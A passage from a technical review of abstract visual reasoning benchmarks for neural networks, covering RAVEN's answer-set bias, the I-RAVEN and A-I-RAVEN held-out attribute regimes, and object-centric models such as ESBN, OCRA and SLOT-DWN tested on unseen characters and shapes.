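Later papers usually quote a human average of 84.4%, although the seven layout scores average 84.8%. The difference is too small to matter, but each score may be based on only a few dozen answers, since all seven are within a tenth of a percentage point of what 42, 38, 36 or 35 correct answers out of 44 would give. With 44 answers, chance alone could move a layout's score by ten points in either direction.

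### How the answers gave themselves away

CoPINet was the first network to pass the human average, scoring 91.4% in 2019. It contrasts the eight answer choices with one another to find what distinguishes them. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed that comparing the answer choices is enough to find the right one on RAVEN.

RAVEN's program makes each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the correct answer and keeping the rest. The correct answer therefore has the most common value of every attribute. In the table below, the correct answer is a pentagon of size 4 and shade 6, and the other seven answers come from RAVEN's method or from the method Hu and colleagues designed to replace it.

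| Answer | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | Pentagon, size 4, shade 6 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 6 |
| 2 | Circle, size 4, shade 6 | Circle, size 4, shade 6 |
| 3 | Square, size 4, shade 6 | Pentagon, size 2, shade 6 |
| 4 | Pentagon, size 2, shade 6 | Circle, size 2, shade 6 |
| 5 | Pentagon, size 5, shade 6 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 3 |
| 6 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 2 | Circle, size 4, shade 3 |
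| 7 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 3 | Pentagon, size 2, shade 3 |
| 8 | Pentagon, size 4, shade 8 | Circle, size 2, shade 3 |

In the RAVEN column, six answers are pentagons, six have size 4 and five have shade 6. Only answer 1 has all three majority values, so a solver can find it by counting values, without seeing the matrix.

The replacement method picks three attributes and one new value for each. It starts with the correct answer and adds a copy with the first attribute changed. It then copies both answers with the second attribute changed, and copies all four with the third attribute changed, which makes eight. In the I-RAVEN column, the first change turns the pentagon into a circle, the second reduces the size to 2 and the third lightens the shade to 3. Every value now appears four times, so no value has a majority.

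Hu and colleagues used this method to make new answer choices for all of RAVEN's puzzles and called the result Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. They then trained two networks on each version, once with the whole puzzle and once with only the answer choices.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, whole puzzle | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ResNet, answers only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |
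| CoPINet, answers only | 94.2% | 14.2% |

On RAVEN, both networks scored higher without the matrix as input. On I-RAVEN, these context-blind versions scored close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing, and the full CoPINet's accuracy fell by almost half.

Spratley and colleagues also found the flaw, and their own answers-only model scored above 90%. They had noticed that the ResNet in the original RAVEN paper did better on 3×3 grids than on 2×2 grids, and nearly 14 points better again when another shape enclosed the grid, though both changes should make a puzzle harder. They left the answers unchanged and recommended that networks score each answer separately, because a network that never compares the answers can't detect which values are most common. Hu and colleagues' results support this, since their network SRAN, which scores answers separately, had an accuracy of 60.7% on RAVEN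 and 60.8% on I-RAVEN.

Another team repaired RAVEN differently, producing RAVEN-FAIR, but some of the bias remained. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report in their survey that a context-blind ResNet scores 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR, and recommend I-RAVEN instead.

### Above the human average, with familiar rules

The first reliable scores above the human average date from 2020. Rel-Base scores each answer separately, so its 91.7% on RAVEN can't have come from counting which values are most common among the answers, and it beat the human score in every layout. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN in the same year. Later networks have done slightly better, including CPCNet with 98.5% and DRNet with 97.6%.

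The comparison with people is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the human scores come from the original RAVEN, where test-takers could also have used the majority values. Spratley and colleagues show that this trick is simple enough to do by hand. People who used it would probably score lower on I-RAVEN, for which the survey lists no human result.

These networks also trained on the same layouts, rules and attributes that appear in the test. Spratley and colleagues tested networks on new layouts. They trained Rel-Base on left-right puzzles only, and it solved 90.1% of new left-right puzzles but 32.7% of up-down ones. A second network, Rel-AIR, first splits each panel into separate objects and records each one's position and size. It scored 98.1% on the left-right puzzles and 66.8% on the up-down ones. After training on 2×2 grids, Rel-AIR scored 67.0% on 3×3 grids, and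 Rel-Base scored 41.6%.

Finding the objects first therefore helped a great deal, but the part of Rel-AIR that does this had already trained on pictures from every layout. The team also used accuracy on the new layout to decide when to stop training. In addition, the new layouts keep the old pairings of rules and attributes, so a network that has learned "size increases" for objects on the left needs only the same rule for objects at the top.

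### An attribute that stays constant in training

Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, changed the pairings themselves. A-I-RAVEN stands for Attributeless-I-RAVEN. Its main regimes hold out one attribute *a* by restricting the rules that can apply to it:

- in training and validation, *a* is always constant along a row;
- in the test, *a* follows a progression, arithmetic or a distribution of three values.

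In both training and testing, all four rules can apply to every attribute except the held-out one. If colour is held out, a network can learn progression on size and type, but it never trains on a puzzle in which colour changes along a row according to a rule. The test then requires it to apply such a rule to colour.

In PGM's held-out shape-colour regime, the colour of shapes never affects the answer in training, so a network can learn to ignore it. But in A-I-RAVEN's training puzzles, the right answer must have the same colour as the other two panels in its row, so a network benefits from comparing colour between panels. A network that does well on the validation puzzles can tell whether two colours are the same. If it then fails the test, the more likely cause is that it can't apply the other rules to colour, though it may also be unable to judge how far apart two greys are, which is harder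 than telling them apart.

Of the ten regimes, four hold out a single attribute, with number and position counted together because, as in PGM, they constrain each other. Three hold out a pair of attributes. The last three hold out colour, but in training it follows another rule instead of "constant", and in the test it follows one of the other three rules, which include "constant". Each regime has 70,000 puzzles, so researchers can train on all ten with a fraction of the computation PGM requires.

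Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained each of 13 networks three times on each regime. The networks included a simple baseline, several that also appear in PGM comparisons, and two, PrAE and ALANS, that combine a neural network with symbolic reasoning. The table gives the results of SCL, which had the highest average over the ten regimes, alongside the best test score of any of the 13. The last column gives the scores that Małkiński and Mańdziuk later obtained with their own network, PoNG. All figures are percentages.

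| Held-out attribute | Its rule in training | SCL, validation | SCL, test | Best of the 13, test | PoNG, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Constant | 84.4 | 65.1 | 70.0 (DRNet) | 80.3 |
| Number and position | Constant | 94.7 | 76.7 | 77.5 (DRNet) | 79.3 |
| Size | Constant | 94.0 | 65.6 | 65.6 (SCL) | 73.5 |
| Type | Constant | 95.9 | 49.5 | 49.5 (SCL) | 59.4 |
| Colour and size | Constant | 94.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 (SCL) | 44.7 |
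| Colour and type | Constant | 96.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 (SCL) | 34.3 |
| Size and type | Constant | 97.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 (SCL) | 32.1 |
| Colour | Progression | 88.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 (SCL) | 81.4 |
| Colour | Arithmetic | 85.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 (DRNet) | 70.0 |
| Colour | Distribution of three | 83.4 | 63.9 | 65.7 (Rel-Base) | 81.3 |

With the same training procedure, SCL solved 83.4% of ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles. Its accuracy fell to 49.5% with type held out and to 32.0% with colour and type held out. This comparison understates the generalisation gap, because an attribute that never changes makes the training puzzles easier. With type held out, SCL solved 95.9% of the validation puzzles, so the gap was 46.4 percentage points.

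Type was the hardest single attribute, possibly because a progression in type means more or fewer sides, as from triangle to square to pentagon. A network that has only had to check whether two shapes are the same doesn't need to learn that a square comes between a triangle and a pentagon. Size and shade have a more visible order, since size changes how many pixels a shape covers and shade changes how bright those pixels are.

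The scores for number and position are inflated because in four of the seven layouts, each part of the panel holds a single object, so its number and position can't change and the regime withholds nothing. DRNet solved 99.4% of the test puzzles in the centre layout, which is one of these four. It averaged 49.5% in the three layouts with grids (41.8%, 41.3% and 65.4%), compared with 77.5% across all seven.

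Larger networks had no clear advantage. SCL has 0.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), Rel-Base 1.3 million and DRNet 24.7 million, yet their average scores over the ten regimes all lie between 54.1% and 56.3%.

Some of the lower scores reflect poor training rather than poor transfer. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained all the networks with one procedure, whereas some of the networks' designers had tuned the training to their own network or added altered copies of the puzzles. CPCNet scored 70.4% on I-RAVEN with the shared procedure, compared with the 98.5% its designers report, and PrAE scored 19.5% instead of 77.0%. STSN's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across three runs. DRNet and Rel-Base came much closer to their published results, so their scores on the held-out regimes are easier to interpret.

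### The score for ignoring an attribute

I-RAVEN generates its eight answers by doubling their number at each step. This gives a high score to a solver that handles every attribute except the held-out one, so 70% is less impressive than it looks next to chance (12.5%). Neither Hu and colleagues nor Małkiński and Mańdziuk give this solver's score, but it follows from the doubling.

Consider the I-RAVEN answers above, and suppose that shade is the held-out attribute. A solver that works out the right type eliminates the four circles. If it also works out the right size, it eliminates two of the four pentagons. That leaves answers 1 and 5, which differ only in shade, and a guess between them will be right half the time. If the solver must ignore both shade and type, it can use only size, which leaves four answers and a 25% chance of being right. In general, when the solver ignores *m* of the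 three altered attributes, it is left with 2ᵐ answers and scores

1 / 2ᵐ, which is 50% for one attribute, 25% for two and 12.5% for all three.

The centre layout is the best place to check this calculation against real networks. It has one object in a fixed place, so the program can alter only type, size and colour, and every set of answers must vary all three. The next table compares the calculation with the results in this layout for the three networks with the highest averages over the ten regimes. All three solve more than 98% of ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles in this layout, so they should lose few points on the attributes that training covered.

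| Held-out attribute | Score for ignoring it | SCL | DRNet | Rel-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Size | 50% | 66.2% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| Type | 50% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 39.4% |
| Colour and size | 25% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Colour and type | 25% | 25.9% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| Size and type | 25% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The networks transferred rules to colour and size, but less often than their accuracy suggests. A solver that knew the right colour in a share *k* of the puzzles and guessed between two answers in the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting this equal to SCL's 71.3% gives *k* = 0.43, so SCL did about as well as a solver that could apply the rule to colour in 43% of the puzzles. For size, the same calculation gives 32%.

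There is no such evidence for type. The best of the 13 networks in this layout, STSN, scored 48.5%, below the 50% that a solver ignoring type would score. With two attributes held out, a solver that handled one and ignored the other would also score 50%, but the best score for any pair was 41.3%.

Scores below these levels suggest that networks are applying the wrong rule. In training, the right answer always repeats the held-out attribute's value from the rest of its row. Suppose a test row goes from triangle to square and should end in a pentagon, and the only other type among the answers is a square. A network that still applies the "constant" rule to type will always choose the square, whereas one that ignores type would choose it half the time. MRNet, the most extreme example, solved 93.0% of the validation puzzles in the type regime but only 2.7% of the test puzzles in the centre layout,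 far below random guessing. If it had been ignoring type, it would have been right much more often. Counting how many of its wrong answers repeated a type from the same row would show whether it was following the "constant" rule.

In other layouts, the program has more attributes to choose from and may leave the held-out one unaltered, so a solver can ignore it without losing accuracy on those puzzles. In a grid, for example, the program could alter type, size, colour, and either number or position. If it picks three of these four evenly, it leaves the held-out attribute unaltered in a quarter of the puzzles, and a solver that ignores the attribute scores ¼ × 100% + ¾ × 50% = 62.5%. This may explain why SCL scored 58.8% on 2×2 grids with type held out but only 47.5% in the centre layout, even though it scores lower on grids in ordinary puzzles.

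### PoNG and shared rules

SCL and PoNG both contain parts that can apply what they learn in more than one place. SCL divides the vector that describes a panel into groups and runs the same small network on each. If one group records size and another records colour, the network can apply what it learns about a progression in size to colour as well. Training doesn't guarantee that the groups will separate the attributes this way.

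PoNG (Pathways of Normalized Group Convolution) processes the panels along four parallel pathways and adds up the results. Two of them use ordinary processing. The third applies the same operation to each row of the matrix, and the fourth applies one operation to each pair of rows. The last two also normalise their outputs within each group, which preserves the relative differences between values but not the values' absolute size. In the usual form of this step, the network subtracts the group's average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Shades 1, 2 and 3 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do sizes 4, 6 and 8. Because the two progressions now look the same, it should be easier to recognise one after learning the other.

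PoNG beat all 13 earlier networks in nine of the ten regimes and averaged 63.6%, compared with SCL's 56.3%. It also scored 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, the highest result under the common training procedure. Its largest lead was 15.6 points, in the regime where colour follows a distribution of three values in training. It made little progress on pairs of attributes that include type, scoring 34.3% for colour and type and 32.1% for size and type. Its score of 59.4% with type alone held out is uncertain because the standard deviation across three runs was 6.9 points.

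Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed parts of PoNG one at a time to see which ones matter. Without normalisation, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with colour held out and by 6.9 points with size held out, but hardly changed on I-RAVEN. This suggests that normalisation helps with transfer in particular. In the failures they illustrate, the version without normalisation chose an answer that was correct except for the held-out attribute. In one, it missed that the colours in a row became lighter or darker from left to right. These mistakes fit the calculation above, in which a solver that can't apply the rule to one attribute is left with two answers.

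Removing the third and fourth pathways lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with type held out but made little difference with size held out. Removing the ordinary pathways lowered it more, by 9.8 points with type held out and 15.2 with size held out. PoNG also trains on descriptions of each puzzle's rules. These list every combination of rule and attribute separately, which avoids the ambiguity in the descriptions that Barrett and colleagues used for PGM. Without PoNG's descriptions, accuracy fell by 16.2 points on I-RAVEN and by 10.3 points with type held out. Barrett and colleagues found that their descriptions gave almost no benefit on held-out attributes, but the two tests differ in too many ways to explain the difference by format alone.

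### Learning rules for a new line component

The same 2024 paper introduced I-RAVEN-Mesh, which tests whether earlier training helps a network learn about a new kind of object. It overlays each I-RAVEN panel with a pattern of 1 to 12 line segments along the edges of a 2×2 grid. The same four rules apply to the number or position of the lines. For example, the panels in a row might contain two, four and six lines, or one pattern might turn 90 degrees from panel to panel. The shapes underneath still follow their own rules.

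Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained networks on I-RAVEN and then continued training them on part or all of the new set. They compared these networks with ones trained only on the new set. When the networks trained on the smallest part, one sixty-fourth of the training puzzles (about 656), earlier training raised DRNet's accuracy by 50.6 points, SCL's by 34.8, STSN's by 29.6 and PredRNet's by 23.4. When they trained on the whole set, it raised the accuracy of all four by between 5.9 and 20.5 points.

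Much of this benefit may have come from the shapes. A network with earlier training has already learned their rules, while a network without it has to learn them from the same 656 puzzles. Every set of answers includes one that is wrong only in its lines, so the lines are among the three altered attributes. If they account for only one of the three, a network that handles the shapes perfectly and ignores the lines will score 50%.

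DRNet must have done better than that. A network trained from scratch can hardly score below 12.5%, the rate for random guessing, so DRNet's gain of 50.6 points from earlier training puts it at about 63% or more. It had therefore learned something about the lines from a few hundred examples. The same reasoning puts SCL at 47% or more, which it could have reached from the shapes alone. Rel-Base gained less than 15 points from earlier training in the same comparison, although it scored highest of the 13 networks, at 84.9%, when trained from scratch on the whole new set.

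## Same-or-different rules on objects never seen in training

The lines in I-RAVEN-Mesh were a new kind of object, but every network had trained on at least a few hundred puzzles containing them. In a stricter test, a network learns a rule on a few objects and is then tested only on objects it has not seen. Researchers have mostly run this test with the simplest abstract rule, "these two are the same". Ordinary image networks can learn the rule for the shapes they train on, but often fail to apply it to new ones. Networks designed to compare objects do much better. After training on five characters, the best of them score between 91% and 99% on four tasks that use 95 other characters. Their success comes partly from having the comparison built into their design.

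### Same and different in ordinary image networks

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that three-month-old infants and honeybees can learn to tell two identical objects from two different ones. In an early comparison of people and machines, Fleuret and colleagues (2011) used 23 problems known as the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). Each problem sorts drawings of irregular outlines into two categories by an unstated rule. In one problem, every drawing in the first category contains three pairs of identical shapes, and every drawing in the second contains two sets of three identical shapes. People learned the rules from a handful of examples, while the learning programs of the time did far worse even after thousands.

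Eleven of the 23 problems depend on which shapes are the same, and the other twelve on how the shapes are arranged. Convolutional networks, the standard type for recognizing objects in photographs, do much worse on the first group. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, report that ResNet-50, one such network, scored 94.9% on the arrangement problems and 56.9% on the sameness problems after training on 1,000 examples per problem. Guessing would score 50%.

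A convolutional network slides learned templates across an image. Two identical stars and two identical squiggles share no pattern that a template could match, so the network may memorize particular pairs. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, concluded from controlled experiments that these networks do memorize pairs. In their opening example, a convolutional network fails to learn that two curves are the same, even after millions of training images.

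Prior training on other pictures may help networks with this task. Tartaglini and colleagues found that some standard networks can apply the same/different relation to new kinds of image. One was a vision transformer already trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) object that this study left out four of the hardest test sets from their earlier work. They trained networks on 28,000 images of SVRT outlines and tested them on 13 sets of shapes that looked different from those outlines, including filled polygons, arrows and rectangles. ResNet-50 scored 99.0% on new images of the trained kind and averaged 68.9% on the other sets. The CLIP network averaged 72.7% and did not score high on seven of the 13 sets.

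Puebla and Bowers also trained three networks on nine kinds of shape at once, but the networks still did poorly on the remaining four kinds. A different training method may work where more varied examples did not. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to become better at learning new ones.

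### Four tasks with 100 characters

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced four tasks that other researchers still use. All four draw on the same 100 Unicode characters. The experimenters withhold some from training and use only those in the test. In the hardest version that covers all four tasks, only five characters appear in training.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must choose | Chance level | Training problems with five characters |
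|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | Two objects | "Same" or "different" | 50% | 40 |
| Matching a relation | A source pair and two target pairs | The target pair that has the same relation as the source pair | 50% | 480 |
| Distribution of three | A row of three objects, then a second row with one of them missing | The missing object, from four | 25% | 360 |
| Identity rules | A row in the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, then a second row without its last object | The object that continues the pattern, from four | 25% | 8,640 |

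Psychologists had long used versions of these tasks. Matching a relation is hard because the solver has to compare the relation in one pair of objects with the relation in another. Webb and colleagues write that only humans appear able to do this with new objects when the display contains no simpler clue. The distribution-of-three task uses a rule that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's own problems, but without any other rules to track. The identity task goes back to an experiment in which seven-month-old infants heard syllables such as "ga ni ga, li na li" and recognized the ABA pattern in new syllables.

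The same paper presents the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which has two separate parts connected by a memory. The first part turns each object into a vector and stores it in the memory. The second part, the controller, never receives these vectors but writes its own label beside each one. When the next object arrives, the memory compares its vector with the stored ones and returns the label of the closest match, with a number for how close the match is. In the pattern ABA, the third object retrieves the first object's label whatever A is, so the controller can learn the rule from the labels alone.

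With 95 characters held out of training, ESBN scored 100.0% on same/different, 95.0% on matching a relation, 99.7% on distribution of three and 99.2% on identity rules. It also scored 100.0% on same/different after training on only two characters, which allow just four distinct problems. But these tests were visually easy because ESBN received each character in a separate image, one at a time.

### The relational bottleneck

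ESBN keeps the objects' features away from the part of the network that learns the rule. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call this kind of restriction a relational bottleneck in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, which reviews a family of networks that have it. In these networks, the reasoning part receives only comparisons between objects.

A common comparison is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose that training includes two objects with the vectors A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, −0.6). Then

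A · A = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and A · B = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The test uses two unseen objects, C = (−0.28, 0.96) and D = (0.96, 0.28). Their vectors look nothing like the first two, but

C · C = 0.0784 + 0.9216 = 1 and C · D = −0.2688 + 0.2688 = 0.

In the identity task, the reasoning part would therefore receive these values:

| Row | First with second | First with third | Second with third |
|---|---|---|---|
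| A B A (training) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C D C (test) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A B B (training) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C D D (test) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottleneck makes the test rows identical to the training rows, so whatever the network learned about the pattern 0, 1, 0 still applies. Without it, the network would receive unfamiliar vectors in the test.

In practice, two different characters that look alike may have a dot product close to that of two identical ones, so the network has to learn a threshold between "same" and "different". Transfer to new objects therefore depends on whether the part of the network that processes images gives different objects clearly different vectors, even when both are new.

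Object-Centric Relational Abstraction (OCRA), the network that Webb, Mondal and Cohen built in 2023, uses a slightly richer comparison. For objects with vectors *z*₁ and *z*₂, it computes

*φ*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (*z*₁*W* · *z*₂*W*) *w*.

The learned matrix *W* can strengthen the features that matter for a task and weaken the others. The dot product then reduces the two objects to one number, which *w* turns back into a vector. OCRA adds the positions of the two objects to this vector to identify which pair was compared. The results go to a transformer, a network that relates every item in its input to every other. It is used to find patterns among the comparisons, as a person does when noticing that both rows are ABA.

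Webb and colleagues also trained OCRA without the bottleneck, so that a small network could process both objects' vectors freely. With 95 characters held out of training, removing the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 63.6% on matching a relation and from 92.8% to 76.6% on identity rules.

### Context normalisation and extrapolation

The bottleneck deals with new objects but not directly with new amounts, such as sizes larger than any in training. For these, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, proposed temporal context normalisation. It applies the same kind of calculation as PoNG's normalisation to each entry *x* of the objects' vectors, with the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* taken over the objects in the same problem:

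*x*′ = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

If one entry records size, the calculation gives the following results.

| Sizes in a row | Average | Standard deviation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 2.45 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

With context normalisation, a network that has learned the rule "increases" from sizes 1, 2 and 3 receives exactly the same numbers for 7, 8 and 9. The more common batch normalisation averages over many unrelated problems, so a row of unusually large objects would still produce unusually large numbers. However, context normalisation discards the actual sizes and the length of the steps, so a network that receives only the normalised numbers could not learn a rule such as "sizes go up by three".

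Webb and colleagues tested the method on visual analogies, in which the solver sees three objects and picks a fourth that differs from the third as the second differs from the first, in brightness, size or location. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* describes two kinds of extrapolation in this test, shifting the values and rescaling them. The method beat several competing techniques by a considerable margin. But it is unusually well suited to this test, because subtracting the average cancels a shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a rescaling. It also relies on the part that processes images to represent size in a regular way beyond the trained range, which training doesn't guarantee.

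Context normalisation also matters in tasks that have no sizes to compare. The next table shows its effect in the ESBN paper, with 95 characters held out. The transformer in the table has no relational bottleneck.

| Network | Same/different | Matching a relation | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ESBN, with normalisation | 100.0% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
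| ESBN, without | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 95.2% |
| Transformer, with normalisation | 100.0% | 79.8% | 32.1% | 67.1% |
| Transformer, without | 73.7% | 49.9% | 28.0% | 38.6% |

One possible reason for the low scores without normalisation is that an image network trained on five characters gives all unfamiliar characters similar vectors. Normalisation subtracts what these vectors have in common, which leaves the differences between them. Some of the low scores instead reflect a failure to learn the task at all, since ESBN without normalisation scored 50.0% on same/different even when training included all 100 characters.

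The plain transformer scored 100.0% on same/different, so a relational bottleneck isn't always necessary. On the other three tasks, the transformer scored well below ESBN.

### Scores with 95 of 100 characters held out

Later versions of the tasks put all the objects into one image and shift each by up to five pixels in a random direction. A solver must find the objects before it can compare them. ESBN can't do this alone. When Webb, Mondal and Cohen combined it with a module that finds objects, it scored at chance on the first three tasks. The module delivers the objects in random order, and ESBN can't keep track of which is which.

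OCRA, Slot Abstractor and SLOT-DWN are object-centric models, which first split the image into separate objects. All three do this with slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for parts of the image. After a few rounds, each slot usually covers one object. The module learns by redrawing images from its slots, so it needs no labels.

Eren and colleagues published SLOT-DWN in November 2026. It turns each slot into a string of binary digits by checking every entry against a series of thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for example, an entry of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. Small look-up tables then compare two objects, each table taking one digit from the first object and the matching digit from the second. Each table therefore has only four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), even if an unseen object has an unfamiliar string of digits.

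The scores below are for models trained on five characters and tested on the other 95. GAMR moves its attention from place to place in the image and stores what it finds. The slot transformer has the same object-finding module as OCRA but no relational bottleneck.

| Network | Same/different | Matching a relation | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
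| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| GAMR | 83.5% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| Slot transformer | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| OCRA (2023) | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | **92.8%** |
| SLOT-DWN (2026) | **98.6%** | **88.5%** | 84.4% | 91.5% |
| Slot Abstractor (2024) | 96.4% | **91.6%** | **95.2%** | **96.4%** |

SLOT-DWN clearly improves on OCRA in the same/different task and roughly matches it on the other tasks. Eren and colleagues don't compare SLOT-DWN with Slot Abstractor on these tasks, but the scores Mondal and colleagues reported for Slot Abstractor in 2024 are higher than SLOT-DWN's on every task except same/different.

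ResNet-50's 50.1% on distribution of three is twice the chance level, but a simple strategy would do about as well. The four answer choices are the three objects from the first row and one other object. A solver that only avoids repeating an object in the second row can eliminate two choices and guess correctly between the other two half the time, but it has to use the first row to do better.

The scores also need to be compared with those from training on all 100 characters, where OCRA and SLOT-DWN both scored above 97% on all four tasks. ResNet-50 got only 53.8% on matching a relation even with that training, so its 49.9% is weak evidence about transfer. On identity rules, its score fell from 93.3% to 54.8% with fewer training characters. The number of training problems fell only from 10,000 to 8,640, so the main cause must be the small number of different characters. On same/different,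 the training set shrank from 18,810 problems to 40, so part of any fall in scores may come from having so few examples.

Eren and colleagues trained models on the smallest possible number of characters. With two characters, SLOT-DWN scored 85.3% on the same/different task and OCRA scored 66.5%. On the distribution-of-three task, with four characters, the models scored 72.1% and 65.6%. When the researchers also removed reordered versions of the same row from training, SLOT-DWN's score fell to 57.9% and OCRA's fell to 27.4%, close to chance.

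SLOT-DWN's reasoning part also uses far less computation than OCRA's. On same/different, it uses 0.2 million arithmetic operations per problem, compared with 58 million for OCRA's. However, finding the objects takes about 10,800 million operations in both models, so the total saving is only about half a percent.

### A matrix test with unseen shapes

Eren and colleagues also tested SLOT-DWN on 3×3 matrices with one object in each panel. The rules govern shape, size, shade or rotation, and run along rows, columns or diagonals. They trained it on 5,000 puzzles with simple geometric shapes such as triangles and rectangles, then tested it on puzzles with visually distinct shapes such as stars and card suits, but the same sizes, shades and rotations.

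| Network | One rule: trained shapes | One rule: new shapes | Two rules: trained shapes | Two rules: new shapes | Three rules: trained shapes | Three rules: new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 83.7% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| OCRA | 98.3% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.1% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Slot Abstractor | **99.5%** | **92.3%** | **92.1%** | **80.0%** | **88.3%** | **78.3%** |
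| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 70.4% |

All four networks lost accuracy on the new shapes, but much less than ResNet-50 lost on the characters. SLOT-DWN's generalisation gap was 8.8 to 10.6 percentage points, similar to the gaps for OCRA and Slot Abstractor. It scored lower than both because it was already weaker on the trained shapes. Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching digits makes it hard to combine several rules.

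This transfer is easier than transfer to the held-out attributes in PGM, because every attribute that follows a rule in the test also followed one in training. For example, a network learns from triangles that shade can follow a rule, and then has to find that rule in the shades of stars.

Some of the drop in accuracy on new shapes probably comes from vision. The object-finding module had trained on 150,000 images of only the geometric shapes. To see what information it passed on, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from SLOT-DWN's binary digits which attribute a puzzle's rule governed. For rules on size, accuracy was 97.4% with trained shapes and 99.4% with new ones. For rules on rotation, it fell from 64.8% to 40.1%, and for rules on shape, from 57.0% to 44.7%. Guessing among the four attributes would give 25%. The module thus seems to register a star's size reliably, but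 not its rotation.

### Had the vision part already seen the test objects?

For the four character tasks, Webb, Mondal and Cohen trained OCRA's object-finding module on 180,000 images of Unicode characters, excluding the 100 test characters and any that closely resembled them. They then froze the module while the rest of the network learned the rule. Slot Abstractor and SLOT-DWN use the same trained module for these tasks.

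The networks learned the rule from five characters, but their vision parts had already trained on a large and varied collection of similar drawings. OCRA depended on this earlier training. When the researchers trained the whole network on the reasoning tasks alone, its score fell from 85.3% to 58.7% on matching a relation and from 92.8% to 53.5% on identity rules. They defend the earlier training by arguing that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task either.

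The slot transformer is a fairer comparison for OCRA than ResNet-50 because it had the same visual experience as OCRA. On the four tasks, OCRA beat it by 11 to 26 points, and those differences can't come from prior exposure to characters.

### How much of the rule is part of the design?

In the same/different task, the network's built-in dot product already measures how similar two objects are, so the network only has to learn which values count as "same". In the other three tasks, it must also learn to combine several of these measurements.

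Experiments that change how OCRA compares objects confirm that the comparison matters. In one version, Webb, Mondal and Cohen replaced the dot product with a learned operation that also reduced two objects to one number. Scores fell to 50.7% on matching a relation, which is chance, and to 48.1% on identity rules. Reducing two objects to one number was not enough, and the network didn't learn a suitable comparison from the training problems.

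SLOT-DWN's accuracy similarly depends on its wiring. When Eren and colleagues let the network select which digits to compare, instead of always pairing matching ones, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 65.9% on matching a relation and from 84.4% to 67.1% on distribution of three.

Puebla and Bowers make a more serious criticism of ESBN. When they trained it on pairs of SVRT outlines, with each shape centred in its own image, it scored perfectly on all 13 sets of new shapes, but when they placed the shapes at random positions, it couldn't learn the task. They also gave the successful networks two copies of an image of random dots, with a single pixel inverted in one copy. The networks' estimated probability of "same" dropped from almost 1 to almost 0. ESBN had learned to detect whether two whole images were identical, which is a much narrower rule than "these two objects are the same". *Exploring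 the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023), a doctoral thesis, also reports that the performance of ESBN and other networks dropped sharply when shapes moved by up to five pixels, while GAMR's remained stable.

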